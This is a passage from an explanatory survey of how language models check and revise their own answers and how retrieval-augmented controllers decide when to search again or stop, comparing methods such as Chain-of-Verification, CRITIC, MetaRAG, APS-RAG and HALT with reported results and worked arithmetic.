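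In the paper's example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When a separate prompt asked where Clinton was born, it correctly answered Chicago, and the final list omitted her. A model may list a wrong name because it is a likely continuation of the list, while a direct question is more likely to bring out the fact. On questions of this type, about 17% of the names listed by the open model Llama 65B were right, but it answered about 70% of the check questions correctly.

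Dhuliawala and colleagues also had Llama 65B write biographies, and scored them by the share of facts that a separate fact-checking system could support.

| Version | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Check questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Check questions answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Answered separately, then compared with the draft one by one | 71.4% | 12.3 |

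Multiplying the columns gives about 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts in the average draft, and about 8.8 supported and 3.5 unsupported facts in the best revision. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from deleting unsupported facts rather than replacing them with supported ones. This is useful in a biography, but less so for a question that needs one specific answer.

Open check questions, such as "When did the commission report?", work better than yes/no questions, such as "Did the commission report in 2016?", because models tend to answer yes whether or not the stated fact is true. On a set of hard list questions, 22% of the entries in the answers were correct with open check questions and 19% with yes/no questions.

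If the model has learned the wrong year for the pay commission, though, it will probably repeat it when asked in a fresh prompt, so the two answers will agree and the error will stay. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this as the method's main weakness in specialised fields such as engineering, where the details are often missing from the model's training data or out of date.

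### Feedback with and without tools

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model read its own draft, write specific feedback and revise, up to four times. The biggest gains were on tasks where people judged the style or quality of the result. On dialogue, judges preferred GPT-4's revised responses to its first ones 74.6% of the time. On school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which left it nothing to revise. When an external source identified which answers were wrong, the gain grew to more than five points.

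*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lets the model use tools to criticise its draft answers. For factual questions, the model can search Google several times before criticising the draft. It revises the answer up to three times, but stops early if two revisions in a row leave it unchanged. For mathematics, the model writes its answer as a program, and a Python interpreter runs it and reports the result.

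| Method | Who checks the draft | New information | Change to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | The model that wrote it | None | Full rewrite, up to four times |
| Chain-of-Verification | The same model, with the draft hidden | None | One rewrite, often shorter |
| CRITIC | The same model with a tool | Search results or program output | Rewrite, up to three times |
| RARR | PaLM, whichever model wrote the draft | Search results | Small edits to failed claims |

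The source of the feedback affects accuracy more than the number of rewrites does. In Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, the model checks its own draft without new evidence. In CRITIC's question answering, the model also checks its own draft, but with new evidence, which it can still misread. When a program, a fixed rule or another model checks the draft, the result no longer depends only on the model that wrote it.

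Gou and colleagues ran CRITIC with and without its search engine, so their results show how much the retrieved evidence contributes. The figures are exact-match scores for ChatGPT on 500 questions from each dataset. AmbigNQ is a version of Natural Questions that accepts several answers when a question is ambiguous.

| Version | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft from memory | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
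| Revised without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Revised with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| Revised with search, wrong drafts only | 69.6 | 80.9 | 44.3 |
| Draft written with search (ReAct) | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| ReAct draft revised with search | 60.4 | 75.5 | 37.9 |

On HotpotQA, revising a draft written from memory added 0.4 points without search and 7.6 points with it. But a draft written with search already scored 39.1, so most of that gain was available without any revision, and revising this better draft lowered its score slightly. CRITIC did better on the other two datasets. On TriviaQA, drafts written with ReAct's search scored much lower than drafts written from memory, but revision raised them above the drafts written from memory.

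### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023, several papers reported that models could correct their own reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that many of the reported gains came from the test setup. Earlier experiments had stopped the revision loop once a draft matched the known correct answer, so the model could not replace a correct draft with a wrong one.

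The right answers were removed, and the model decided for itself whether to change its draft. It was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and questions from HotpotQA without their passages.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With right answers as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
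| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

The GPT-4 tests used only 100 or 200 questions each, but accuracy also fell with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA fits that conclusion. Its wrong options look somewhat relevant, and telling the model to look for problems in its answer may be enough to push it towards one of them.

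"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" identifies two more flaws in earlier tests. The first is that some initial prompts were unclear. Self-Refine had reported a gain from 44% to 67% on a task where the model must write a sentence that includes up to 30 given words, but its feedback prompt explained the task better than its first prompt did. With a clearer first prompt, the draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. The second flaw is that revision uses extra model calls, and earlier tests did not compare it with simpler methods that used the same number. On GSM8K problems, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

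Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting its own work on general tasks without outside help. Models could correct their work when given reliable external feedback, which they were good at using but bad at producing themselves. Correction also worked after fine-tuning on large amounts of training data, often more than 100,000 examples.

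The review allows for exceptions, mainly tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Chain-of-Verification suits list questions because the model can check each name separately. The review also calls RARR's comparison of drafts with revisions "unfair", since RARR could have searched before writing. That criticism matters only for the claim that a model can improve its best work. It doesn't apply to correcting an existing unsourced text, when it is too late to search before writing.

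### When revision raises accuracy

Huang and colleagues found that revision failed on problems that GPT-4 mostly got right the first time. This is the hardest case for revision to improve, as simple algebra shows.

Let $a$ be the share of drafts that are right. The checker flags a share $t$ of the wrong drafts, and revision repairs a share $r$ of those it flagged. It also raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of the right drafts, and revision spoils a share $d$ of those. If the system revises only flagged drafts, accuracy changes by

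$$\Delta = (1-a)\,t\,r - a\,f\,d.$$

Suppose a checker flags 60% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones, and a reviser then corrects half of the flagged wrong drafts but makes half of the flagged right ones wrong.

| Initial accuracy | Gained | Lost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.30 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9.0 points | 0.70 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 95% | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 points | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.75 points | −3.25 points |

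The same checker and reviser help the weaker system and harm the stronger one, because the stronger one has few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

$$a^* = \frac{tr}{tr + fd} = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.05} \approx 86\%.$$

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, treats the two products as a correction rate $c = tr$ and a corruption rate $\gamma = fd$. Revision then improves accuracy only if $c > \frac{a}{1-a}\gamma$. At 95% accuracy, the correction rate must be more than 19 times the corruption rate, so the system in the example would have to repair over 95% of its wrong drafts. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 3% would be much easier. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) finds this effect especially relevant to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering and already get most questions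 right.

The formula also explains the effect of giving the loop the right answers. That sets $f$ to zero, so revision can't lower accuracy however bad the reviser is. Reitich applied this to GPT-4's results on GSM8K. With the right answers supplied, the score rose from 191 to 195 out of 200, so GPT-4 repaired four of its nine errors. Without them, the score fell to 183 after one round, so GPT-4 made at least eight right answers wrong, and possibly as many as 17.

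CRITIC's results allow a similar estimate. On HotpotQA, where 32.7% of ChatGPT's drafts were right, revising only the wrong drafts added 11.6 points and revising all of them added 7.6, so revision presumably spoiled right answers worth about 4 points. That would mean it corrected about 17% of the wrong drafts and spoiled about 12% of the right ones. At those rates, the break-even accuracy is about 58%, well above ChatGPT's.

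Such rates can't be relied on for another model or another set of questions. In Reitich's arithmetic tests, rates pooled over easy and hard problems gave poor predictions when the mix changed. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder for them to correct. If so, $t$ and $r$ fall as $a$ rises.

### Tests on newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five newer models review their own answers without tools or outside feedback. Their tests included SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions and are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) asks expert-level questions. The table uses the multiple-choice parts of both. The paper reports the shares of answers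 that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and the correction and corruption rates can be calculated from these.

| Model and test | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | +1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
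| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | +6.5 |

The earlier conclusion no longer holds for SAT. The models could check their answers against the stated conditions, so they had few or no false alarms, and revision helped even at 97% accuracy. This fits Kamoi and colleagues' exception for tasks that are easy to check.

The gains on the other tests are less impressive than they look. Gemini 3 Pro's rates on BBEH give a break-even accuracy of about 88%, not far above its starting accuracy of 84%. DeepSeek V3.1 gained 6.5 points on HLE but lost 63% of the answers it had got right. That looks more like guessing again than finding errors, since a model that starts at 13.5% on a multiple-choice test can gain from a fresh guess without having learned anything about its first one. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with a majority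 vote over more first answers, which might have gained as much from the same extra computation.

Claude Haiku 4.5 revised too readily when asked to review its clues in the word game Codenames. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. The model seems to have treated the request for a review as a request for a different clue.

Other evidence suggests that newer models can gain from reviewing their answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently when it refined its answers, though each further round helped less. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) separates spotting an error from fixing it by telling models whether their first answers to multiple-choice questions were right. Compared with unaided reflection, this raised accuracy by 7.4 points for GPT-4o but only 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1, so even perfect error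 detection would have added little for R1. After the first revision, further rounds contributed almost nothing, even when a different model did the revising.

Newer models often gain a little from correcting themselves, and sometimes a lot, so "cannot self-correct" is too strong a description of them. The gains are dependable only when the model can test its answer. For example, it cannot test an answer about the date of a government report without a search.

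### Another model as the checker

A checker from the same model family as the writer was probably trained on much of the same text, so it may have learned the same falsehoods. Self-RAG approving its own wrong answer about *The Lie* was an extreme case. Model judges may also show self-preference, rating their own text above equally good text by others. One plausible reason is that a model writes phrasing it rates as likely. If likely phrasing makes a text seem more correct, the judge will overrate its own work.

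Shared false beliefs lower the detection rate $t$ without lowering the false-alarm rate $f$, while leniency lowers both. So when most drafts are right, a lenient checker might do less damage than a strict one, though it would also catch fewer errors.

Models may miss errors in a draft partly because of how the draft is presented to them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studies a "blind spot" in which models fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct in text from another source. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the benchmark isolates this gap by deliberately inserting errors. A designer might therefore get part of the benefit of a second model by starting a new conversation and presenting the draft as someone else's. This wouldn't help when the model has learned a fact incorrectly.

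Using a model from another family to check a draft should make shared errors less common, though all the major families learn from much of the same public web. There is little evidence that this helps. Reitich gave one model a worked solution by another and had it solve the same 500 arithmetic problems again.

| Solution from | Model that answers | Accuracy before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after |
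|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 83.8% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 34.6% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 85.2% |

Both rows pair models from different families. Help from the stronger model raised the weaker one to roughly the stronger one's level, but help from the weaker model seriously hurt the stronger one's performance. The help came as worked solutions, and a reviewer that only points out errors might do less damage. Still, the results suggest that a checker's skill at the task matters more than its family.

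Revising a correct answer can break it, and adding material from another model to the prompt can increase that risk. In a second experiment, Reitich asked a model to revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, compared with 100 when the prompt also included material from another model.

### Code and fixed rules

A program can check some properties of an answer exactly, such as whether a sentence contains all the required words or whether a sum is right. The writer's false beliefs don't affect the result, but the program checks only what its rules cover. For the pay commission, a sensible rule would be that a report can't come before the commission's first year, 2014. The false date, 2016, would pass.

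CRITIC's Python interpreter has the same limit. It can show that a program crashed or returned an implausible number, but a program that adds where it should subtract runs without an error. ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it, so most of that gain came from having the model recheck its answer. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 2.1 points with the interpreter and lost 1.8 without it. On SVAMP, another set of mathematics problems, that model lost 3.3 points with or without the interpreter.

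Many rules in finance are simple formulas. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) used a language model to translate accounting and regulatory requirements into more than 80 formal rules in SMT-LIB, a language for programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold at once. One rule defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets.

VERAFI, short for "Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence", puts these rules into the prompt of its model, Claude Sonnet 4, and instructs the model to check its own calculations against them. Despite the name, it doesn't run the rules on the finished answer. In Akinfaderin and Subramanian's description, the system would calculate return on assets by dividing by total assets, although their own rule requires average total assets. A program that checked the finished calculation could catch that mismatch every time, while a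 rule in a prompt only makes the mistake less likely. Neither would detect net income copied from the wrong year.

On questions about the filings of four companies, plain RAG with reranking scored 52.4% for factual correctness. Adding a calculator, Python and web search raised the score to 90.4%, and adding the rules raised it to 94.7%. The tools clearly helped, but the 4.3-point gain from the rules is much less certain. The published recall and hit rates for retrieval are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test had only 21 questions and that each would be worth 4.8 points. The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same family as the model that wrote the answers.

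## The controller that runs, repeats and stops the loop

After every step, the controller selects the next action or stops the loop. If a checker flags a wrong date, for example, the controller determines whether the system rewrites the sentence, searches again or leaves the draft alone.

### A formal definition

Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, model the controller's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions made without full information. Here the missing information is what the collection contains, because the controller sees only the passages that its searches return. The process has seven parts,

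$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \Omega, \mathcal{O}, \pi, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T} \rangle.$$

The table explains them with the earlier question about which novel by the author of *Armada* Steven Spielberg was going to film.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | Hidden states: the knowledge that the question needs | The articles on *Armada* and Ernest Cline, before any search finds them |
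| $\mathcal{A}$ | Actions: search, reason, use another tool or stop | Search for "Ernest Cline" |
| $\Omega$ | Possible observations | The passages that a search might return |
| $\mathcal{O}(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ | The probability of each observation | How likely that search is to return the article on Cline |
| $\mathcal{M}_t$ | The memory at step $t$ | The question, the passages so far and any conclusions |
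| $\pi(a_t \mid \mathcal{M}_t)$ | The policy | The probability of searching again, given that memory |
| $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | How the hidden state changes | It usually doesn't, since a search leaves the articles as they were |

There is also a step limit, $T_{\max}$. In pseudocode, the controller works like this:

```
memory = [question]
repeat at most T_max times:
    action = policy(memory)
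    if action is STOP:
        leave the loop
    if action is SEARCH(query):
        add retriever(query) to memory
    if action is REASON(conclusion):
        add conclusion to memory
    if action is USE_TOOL(tool, input):
        add tool(input) to memory
return write_answer(memory)
```

Mishra and colleagues intend the policy to be a language model, but the loop also works with a fixed rule, which is a policy that gives one action a probability of 1.

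A good policy gets right answers without wasting effort. If $y$ is the final answer, $y^*$ the ideal one, $R$ the reward for quality and $C(a_t)$ the cost of an action in time, tokens or fees, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y, y^*) - \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C(a_t)\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the designer cares about cost.

The sum covers the whole run, which matters for multi-hop questions. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and each search carries a penalty of 0.05 after multiplying by $\lambda$. Without a search, the model has a 20% chance of answering the *Armada* question correctly. The article on the novel raises that to 22%, and the article on Cline then raises it to 90%. A controller that looks only one step ahead would stop before the first search, because that search adds 0.02 to the expected score and its penalty is 0.05. Together, the two searches add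 0.70, and their penalties total 0.10.

A controller can't compute this reward while it runs, because the right answer isn't available. Reinforcement learning produces learned policies by training on questions with known answers. At run time, the controller has to rely on substitutes such as a sufficiency score or a checker's verdict.

### A rule or a model as the policy

Designers often write a fixed policy as a state machine, which is a list of states with a rule for leaving each one. This is one possible version for the *Armada* loop.

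| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The retriever runs the current query | Grade |
| Grade | A model scores the passages for sufficiency | Draft if the score is at least 0.5 or this was the third search, otherwise Rewrite query |
| Rewrite query | A model writes a query for the missing fact | Search |
| Draft | A model writes or revises the answer | Check |
| Check | A model scores the draft's support | Stop if the score is at least 0.5 or this was the second draft, otherwise Draft |

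The table limits a run to three searches and nine model calls, but it has two gaps. After three failed searches, the system drafts an answer anyway, because it has no state for abstaining. And if the checker finds that the draft lacks a fact, the controller can only trigger another draft, because no rule leads from Check back to Search.

When the model chooses the next action, the code puts the memory and a list of available actions into a prompt. The model replies with an action, such as a search for "Ernest Cline", and the code runs it and adds the result to the memory. The model can go back to searching after a failed check, even if the designer didn't foresee the need.

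A model that chooses the actions can fail in ways that a state machine can't. Mishra and colleagues describe agents that keep rewording a query and getting the same unhelpful documents, and agents that lose track of the original question after a long series of observations. An agent may also mistake the error message from a failed tool call for a real result. So even when a model chooses the actions, the code normally enforces the step limit. Mishra and colleagues report that companies favour predictable, constrained designs, while academic prototypes more often let a model use its tools freely.

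A controller can also choose a whole workflow at the start. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) trains a small network to do this for each question and scores its choices by correctness minus a weighted cost.

### MetaRAG

An early controller with an explicit diagnosis is MetaRAG, from *Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024). (The 2026 *MetaRAG* mentioned earlier is a separate paper.) One part of the system answers the question, and another part monitors, evaluates and plans:

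1. **Monitor.** A small question-answering model, a fine-tuned T5-large, answers the same question. If its answer is similar enough to the main model's, the system accepts the main model's answer. If the similarity is below 0.4, evaluation begins.
2. **Evaluate.** The main model judges whether it could answer from memory. An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, tests the retrieved passages. The system also looks for common reasoning errors, such as using only part of the evidence.
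3. **Plan.** If knowledge is missing, the system rewrites the query to target the gap and searches again. If the knowledge is there but the reasoning is faulty, it revises the unsupported steps, or relies more on the passages and less on memory, or the reverse.

The cycle runs at most five times. Code turns the scores into actions, so MetaRAG is a fixed pipeline, although models supply the scores.

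*A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková, 2026) rebuilt the system with GPT-3.5, the model used in the original study. The table gives exact-match scores, in per cent, on 500 questions from each dataset.

| System | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, rebuilt | 2WikiMultihopQA, original | 2WikiMultihopQA, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 24.6 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 28.9 |
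| ReAct | 24.8 | 31.8 | 21.0 | 31.0 |
| FLARE | 29.2 | 33.6 | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| MetaRAG | 37.8 | 34.2 | 42.8 | 33.4 |

MetaRAG's lead over plain RAG shrank from 13.2 points to 3.4 on HotpotQA, and from 24.0 to 4.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková suggest this happened because OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 in the meantime, and because the original team had not released its test questions, its prompts for the competing methods or the details of its retriever.

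The MetaRAG paper concludes that MetaRAG beats every competing method. It did have the highest exact-match scores, but FLARE and IRCoT both had a higher F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA. On HotpotQA, MetaRAG's exact match was 0.6 points higher than FLARE's, a difference of three questions out of 500. The paper marks this difference as statistically significant, but it is too small to reach the usual 5% level in a two-sided paired test. MetaRAG also needed about 15 model calls per question.

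The rebuilt system did better when it intervened less. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková varied the monitor's threshold on the 2WikiMultihopQA questions.

| Threshold | Exact match | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33.4% | 38.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 37.8% | 45.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 38.1% | 46.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 35.4% | 42.6 | 1.1 |

In MetaRAG, lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 raised exact match by 4.7 points and cut searches by more than half. The best setting would probably do a little worse on new questions, because it was chosen on the same questions used to report the results. Still, the pattern fits the idea that false alarms put right answers at risk by triggering revision. MetaRAG treats disagreement with T5-large as a warning, and T5-large is much weaker than GPT-3.5, so many of the warnings may have been false.

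Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková offer another explanation. They infer that the passages often already contained the evidence, but the main model failed to connect it. Among the 2WikiMultihopQA questions that needed a search, GPT-3.5 judged the passages sufficient for only 33.6%, while the entailment model classified 72.9% of the answers as supported by the passages. But the entailment model may have accepted too many answers. It classified about 72% of the answers to all the questions as supported, while only 33.4% of the final answers were exact matches. If the answers it checked were the final ones, more than half of those it accepted weren't exact matches.

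*Towards Self-cognitive Exploration* (2025) adapts the cycle to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. Its controller finds and repairs paths through the graph that are incomplete or have drifted off topic.

### A draft that fails and a draft that passes

APS-RAG, the system in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, answers staff questions at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. It searches logbooks, maintenance requests, technical reports and chat messages. Over two months of use, staff asked it roughly eight questions a day. They can choose a fast mode, which searches once, or a slower mode with a corrective loop.

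In the slower mode, the system plans the search, retrieves passages and drafts an answer. A fast model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then judges whether the draft answers the question, cites its sources well and is concise. If not, the system rewrites the draft once, without a new search.

The controller then scores the draft:

$$s = 0.4\rho + 0.3g + 0.3c - 0.05n.$$

Here $\rho$ is the relevance of the retrieved evidence, $g$ is how well that evidence grounds the draft, and $c$ is the draft's completeness. The last term subtracts 0.05 for each of the $n$ names in the draft, such as equipment names, that the system can't find in its knowledge graph. If the score is below 0.4, the system searches again.

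Suppose someone asks why the beam failed on Tuesday night. The scores below are invented.

| Draft | Relevance | Grounding | Completeness | Unverified names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.32 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.32 + 0.21 + 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.66 |

The first draft fails because of the penalty for unverified names, without which it would have scored 0.47. Whatever the score, the system also searches again if a draft contains three or more unverified names or if less than half of the retrieved evidence passes its check. The first draft would therefore have failed even without the penalty, because it contains at least three unverified names.

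For the new search, a model broadens the query, and the controller may switch search methods, for example by dropping keyword search and the knowledge graph and using only embeddings. The controller allows at most two extra rounds, then returns the best draft it has, even if every draft has failed.

The Argonne team set the weights by hand from experience. A weighted sum lets one strength make up for an unrelated weakness. A complete draft with highly relevant passages would score 0.70 even if those passages supported none of its claims. That draft would pass on its score alone, and only the check by Claude Haiku might detect the missing support.

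The controller's decisions also depend on which version of a draft it scores. At one stage, it scored drafts after the software had formatted them for display, which caused needless rounds. Scoring the raw draft fixed the problem.

### What the loop did for APS-RAG

The Argonne team tested five versions on 50 questions that a model had written from the facility's records. Each reference answer was a list of facts, some marked as vital. In the table, recall is the share of vital facts that an answer includes, and the hallucination rate is the share of its claims that the retrieved evidence doesn't support. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers and Claude models judged them.

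| Version | Recall | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 63.8% | 11.2% | 58.8% | 63.1 |
| Hybrid search (keywords and embeddings) | 65.5% | 9.4% | 65.0% | 73.3 |
| Hybrid search with the loop | 66.1% | 7.9% | 60.6% | 67.1 |
| Hybrid search and knowledge graph | 69.1% | 11.3% | 61.9% | 69.2 |
| Hybrid search and knowledge graph with the loop | 70.3% | 8.7% | 64.1% | 71.2 |

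Adding the loop to hybrid search lowered the hallucination rate from 9.4% to 7.9% and raised recall by only 0.6 points, but accuracy fell by 4.4 points and F1 by 6.2. Adding it to the version with the knowledge graph raised accuracy and F1. With 50 questions, changes this size are probably noise, and none of the differences in recall between versions was statistically significant.

The fall in hallucinations is the most consistent result, since it appears in both pairs, but it is still uncertain. On a harder subset of 19 questions, removing the loop slightly lowered the hallucination rate, from 7.7% to 7.1%. Removing the check, which is one call to a fast model, raised the rate to 11.4% on the same subset and left recall almost unchanged. If these results held up in a larger test, they would mean that the check improves faithfulness more than the whole loop does.

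The reranker was the only part of APS-RAG with a statistically reliable effect. Replacing it with an older method, in which a language model scored the passages, lowered recall on the 19 questions by 32.8 points, with a confidence interval from 19.1 to 47.4. But the older method gave no usable ranking for 63% of the questions, so the drop shows how much damage a failed reranker can do rather than how much a good one adds. In a separate test, three working rerankers differed by less than four points in how high they placed the first relevant document.

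The team also varied the controller's threshold on the 19 questions, with a cap of three rounds. As the threshold increased from 0.3, the quality measures rose a little, levelled off at thresholds of about 0.7 to 0.8, and fell at 0.9. By 0.5, the system was searching again for nearly every question, so the threshold no longer separated good drafts from bad ones. In another test, most of the improvement came from the first extra round.

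### Matching the correction to the problem

A single score also hides what is wrong with a draft. In APS-RAG, poor evidence and poor use of good evidence lower the same number, and both lead to another search. They need different remedies:

| State of the evidence | Suitable action |
|---|---|
| A needed fact is missing | Search for that fact |
| Sources contradict each other | Look for another source |
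| The evidence is sufficient but the draft misuses it | Rewrite the draft |
| The question is ambiguous, or a mistake would be costly | Ask a person |
| The evidence supports the draft | Do nothing |

MetaRAG's planner makes some of these distinctions. CRAG's thresholds separate good passages from bad before a draft exists, so they can't detect when the draft misuses a passage. Asking a person is slow, and Mishra and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve whatever the system sends them.

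The last row matters as well. Up to a point, the rebuilt MetaRAG became more accurate as its monitor left more answers alone.

### When to stop

With any stopping rule, a controller can stop too early, before it has the evidence it needs, or too late, when further searches only add cost and distracting passages.

| Rule | Stops when | Too early if | Too late if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap | The system has run a set number of rounds | The question needs one more step | The first round found the answer |
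| Score threshold | The evidence or the draft scores high enough | The evaluator overrates partial evidence | The evaluator underrates good evidence |
| Evidence coverage | Every required fact has a supporting passage | The list of facts is incomplete, or a passage only seems to match | The list includes a fact that the answer doesn't need |
| No new documents | A search returns only passages the system already has | A better query would have found more | Each search brings new but useless passages |

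The last rule is a simple defence against an agent that keeps rewording the same failed query. Most systems combine a step cap with a more selective rule, because a cap guarantees that the loop ends but is not based on the evidence.

A trained model can also decide when to stop. SIM-RAG uses a small critic trained to recognise when the system has enough evidence. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková tested SIM-RAG with Llama 3.3 as the answering model and measured an exact match of 43.1% on HotpotQA. When they added a reranker, the score fell to 21.4%, while MetaRAG's rose from 41.5% to 43.6%. They suggest that the reranker changed the passages in a way the critic wasn't trained to handle. That can't be the whole explanation, because with GPT-3.5 and the same critic and reranker, SIM-RAG scored 41.6%, almost the same as without the reranker. A designer who changes one part of such a system needs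 to test its stopping rule again.

### Stopping when every step has evidence

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) bases its stopping rule on evidence coverage. Before the search begins, a model reads the question and lists the claims the answer will need, one for each step. For the *Armada* question, the claims might be that a certain person wrote *Armada* and that Spielberg was going to film another novel by that person.

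After each search, a verifier compares every claim with every new sentence and labels the pair as a match, a partial match or no match. The verifier is a model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on HotpotQA. HALT remembers the best label that each claim has received. If $E_i$ is all the text retrieved after $i$ searches and $V$ is the verifier's label, the system stops as soon as

$$\min_{k} \; \max_{s \in E_i} V(c_k, s) = \text{match}.$$

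The maximum selects the sentence $s$ that best supports each claim $c_k$, and the minimum selects the claim with the weakest support. An article on *Armada* can therefore support one claim without ending the search, whereas it might end the search under CRAG's rule.

Roh and Han tested HALT on small agents that answer a question by asking themselves follow-up questions, with a limit of eight searches. Each question came with its own small pool of text containing the evidence. An agent with 3 billion parameters rarely stopped by itself, and used all eight searches on 78% to 88% of questions. The table shows how HALT changed that. "Gold" claims come from the benchmark's notes on the evidence, which a real system wouldn't have.

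| Dataset | Exact match, full run | Exact match, HALT with gold claims | Searches saved, gold claims | Searches saved, generated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 30.6% | 29.7% | 45% | 18% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 18.4% | 19.9% | 37% | 17% |
| MuSiQue | 8.3% | 8.6% | 20% | 2% |

Accuracy hardly changed, although on HotpotQA with gold claims the test couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points. The saving was much smaller when a model generated the claims, and it almost vanished on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains of reasoning. Generated claims often differed from the gold ones. HALT also fixes its list of claims before the first search, so it can't add a claim that only becomes apparent later.

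A larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, made the opposite mistake. It nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions, it stopped before HALT had matched every claim. Roh and Han then made it continue on those questions. With generated claims, this raised exact match over each whole dataset by 7.1, 2.8 and 3.6 points, respectively.

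Most of that gain came from searching more, not from the choice of when to stop. On the flagged HotpotQA questions, exact match was 16.2% when the agent stopped by itself, 32.3% when it continued until HALT's stopping condition was met, and 31.1% when it used all eight searches. HALT mainly helped by identifying which questions needed more searching and by stopping before the eighth search on some of them.

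The verifier is also less precise than the rule suggests. Roh and Han replaced each question's claims with those from a different question, which should have meant that HALT almost never stopped. It stopped on only 3.4% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions, but on 19.6% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 67.6% on HotpotQA with the right claims.

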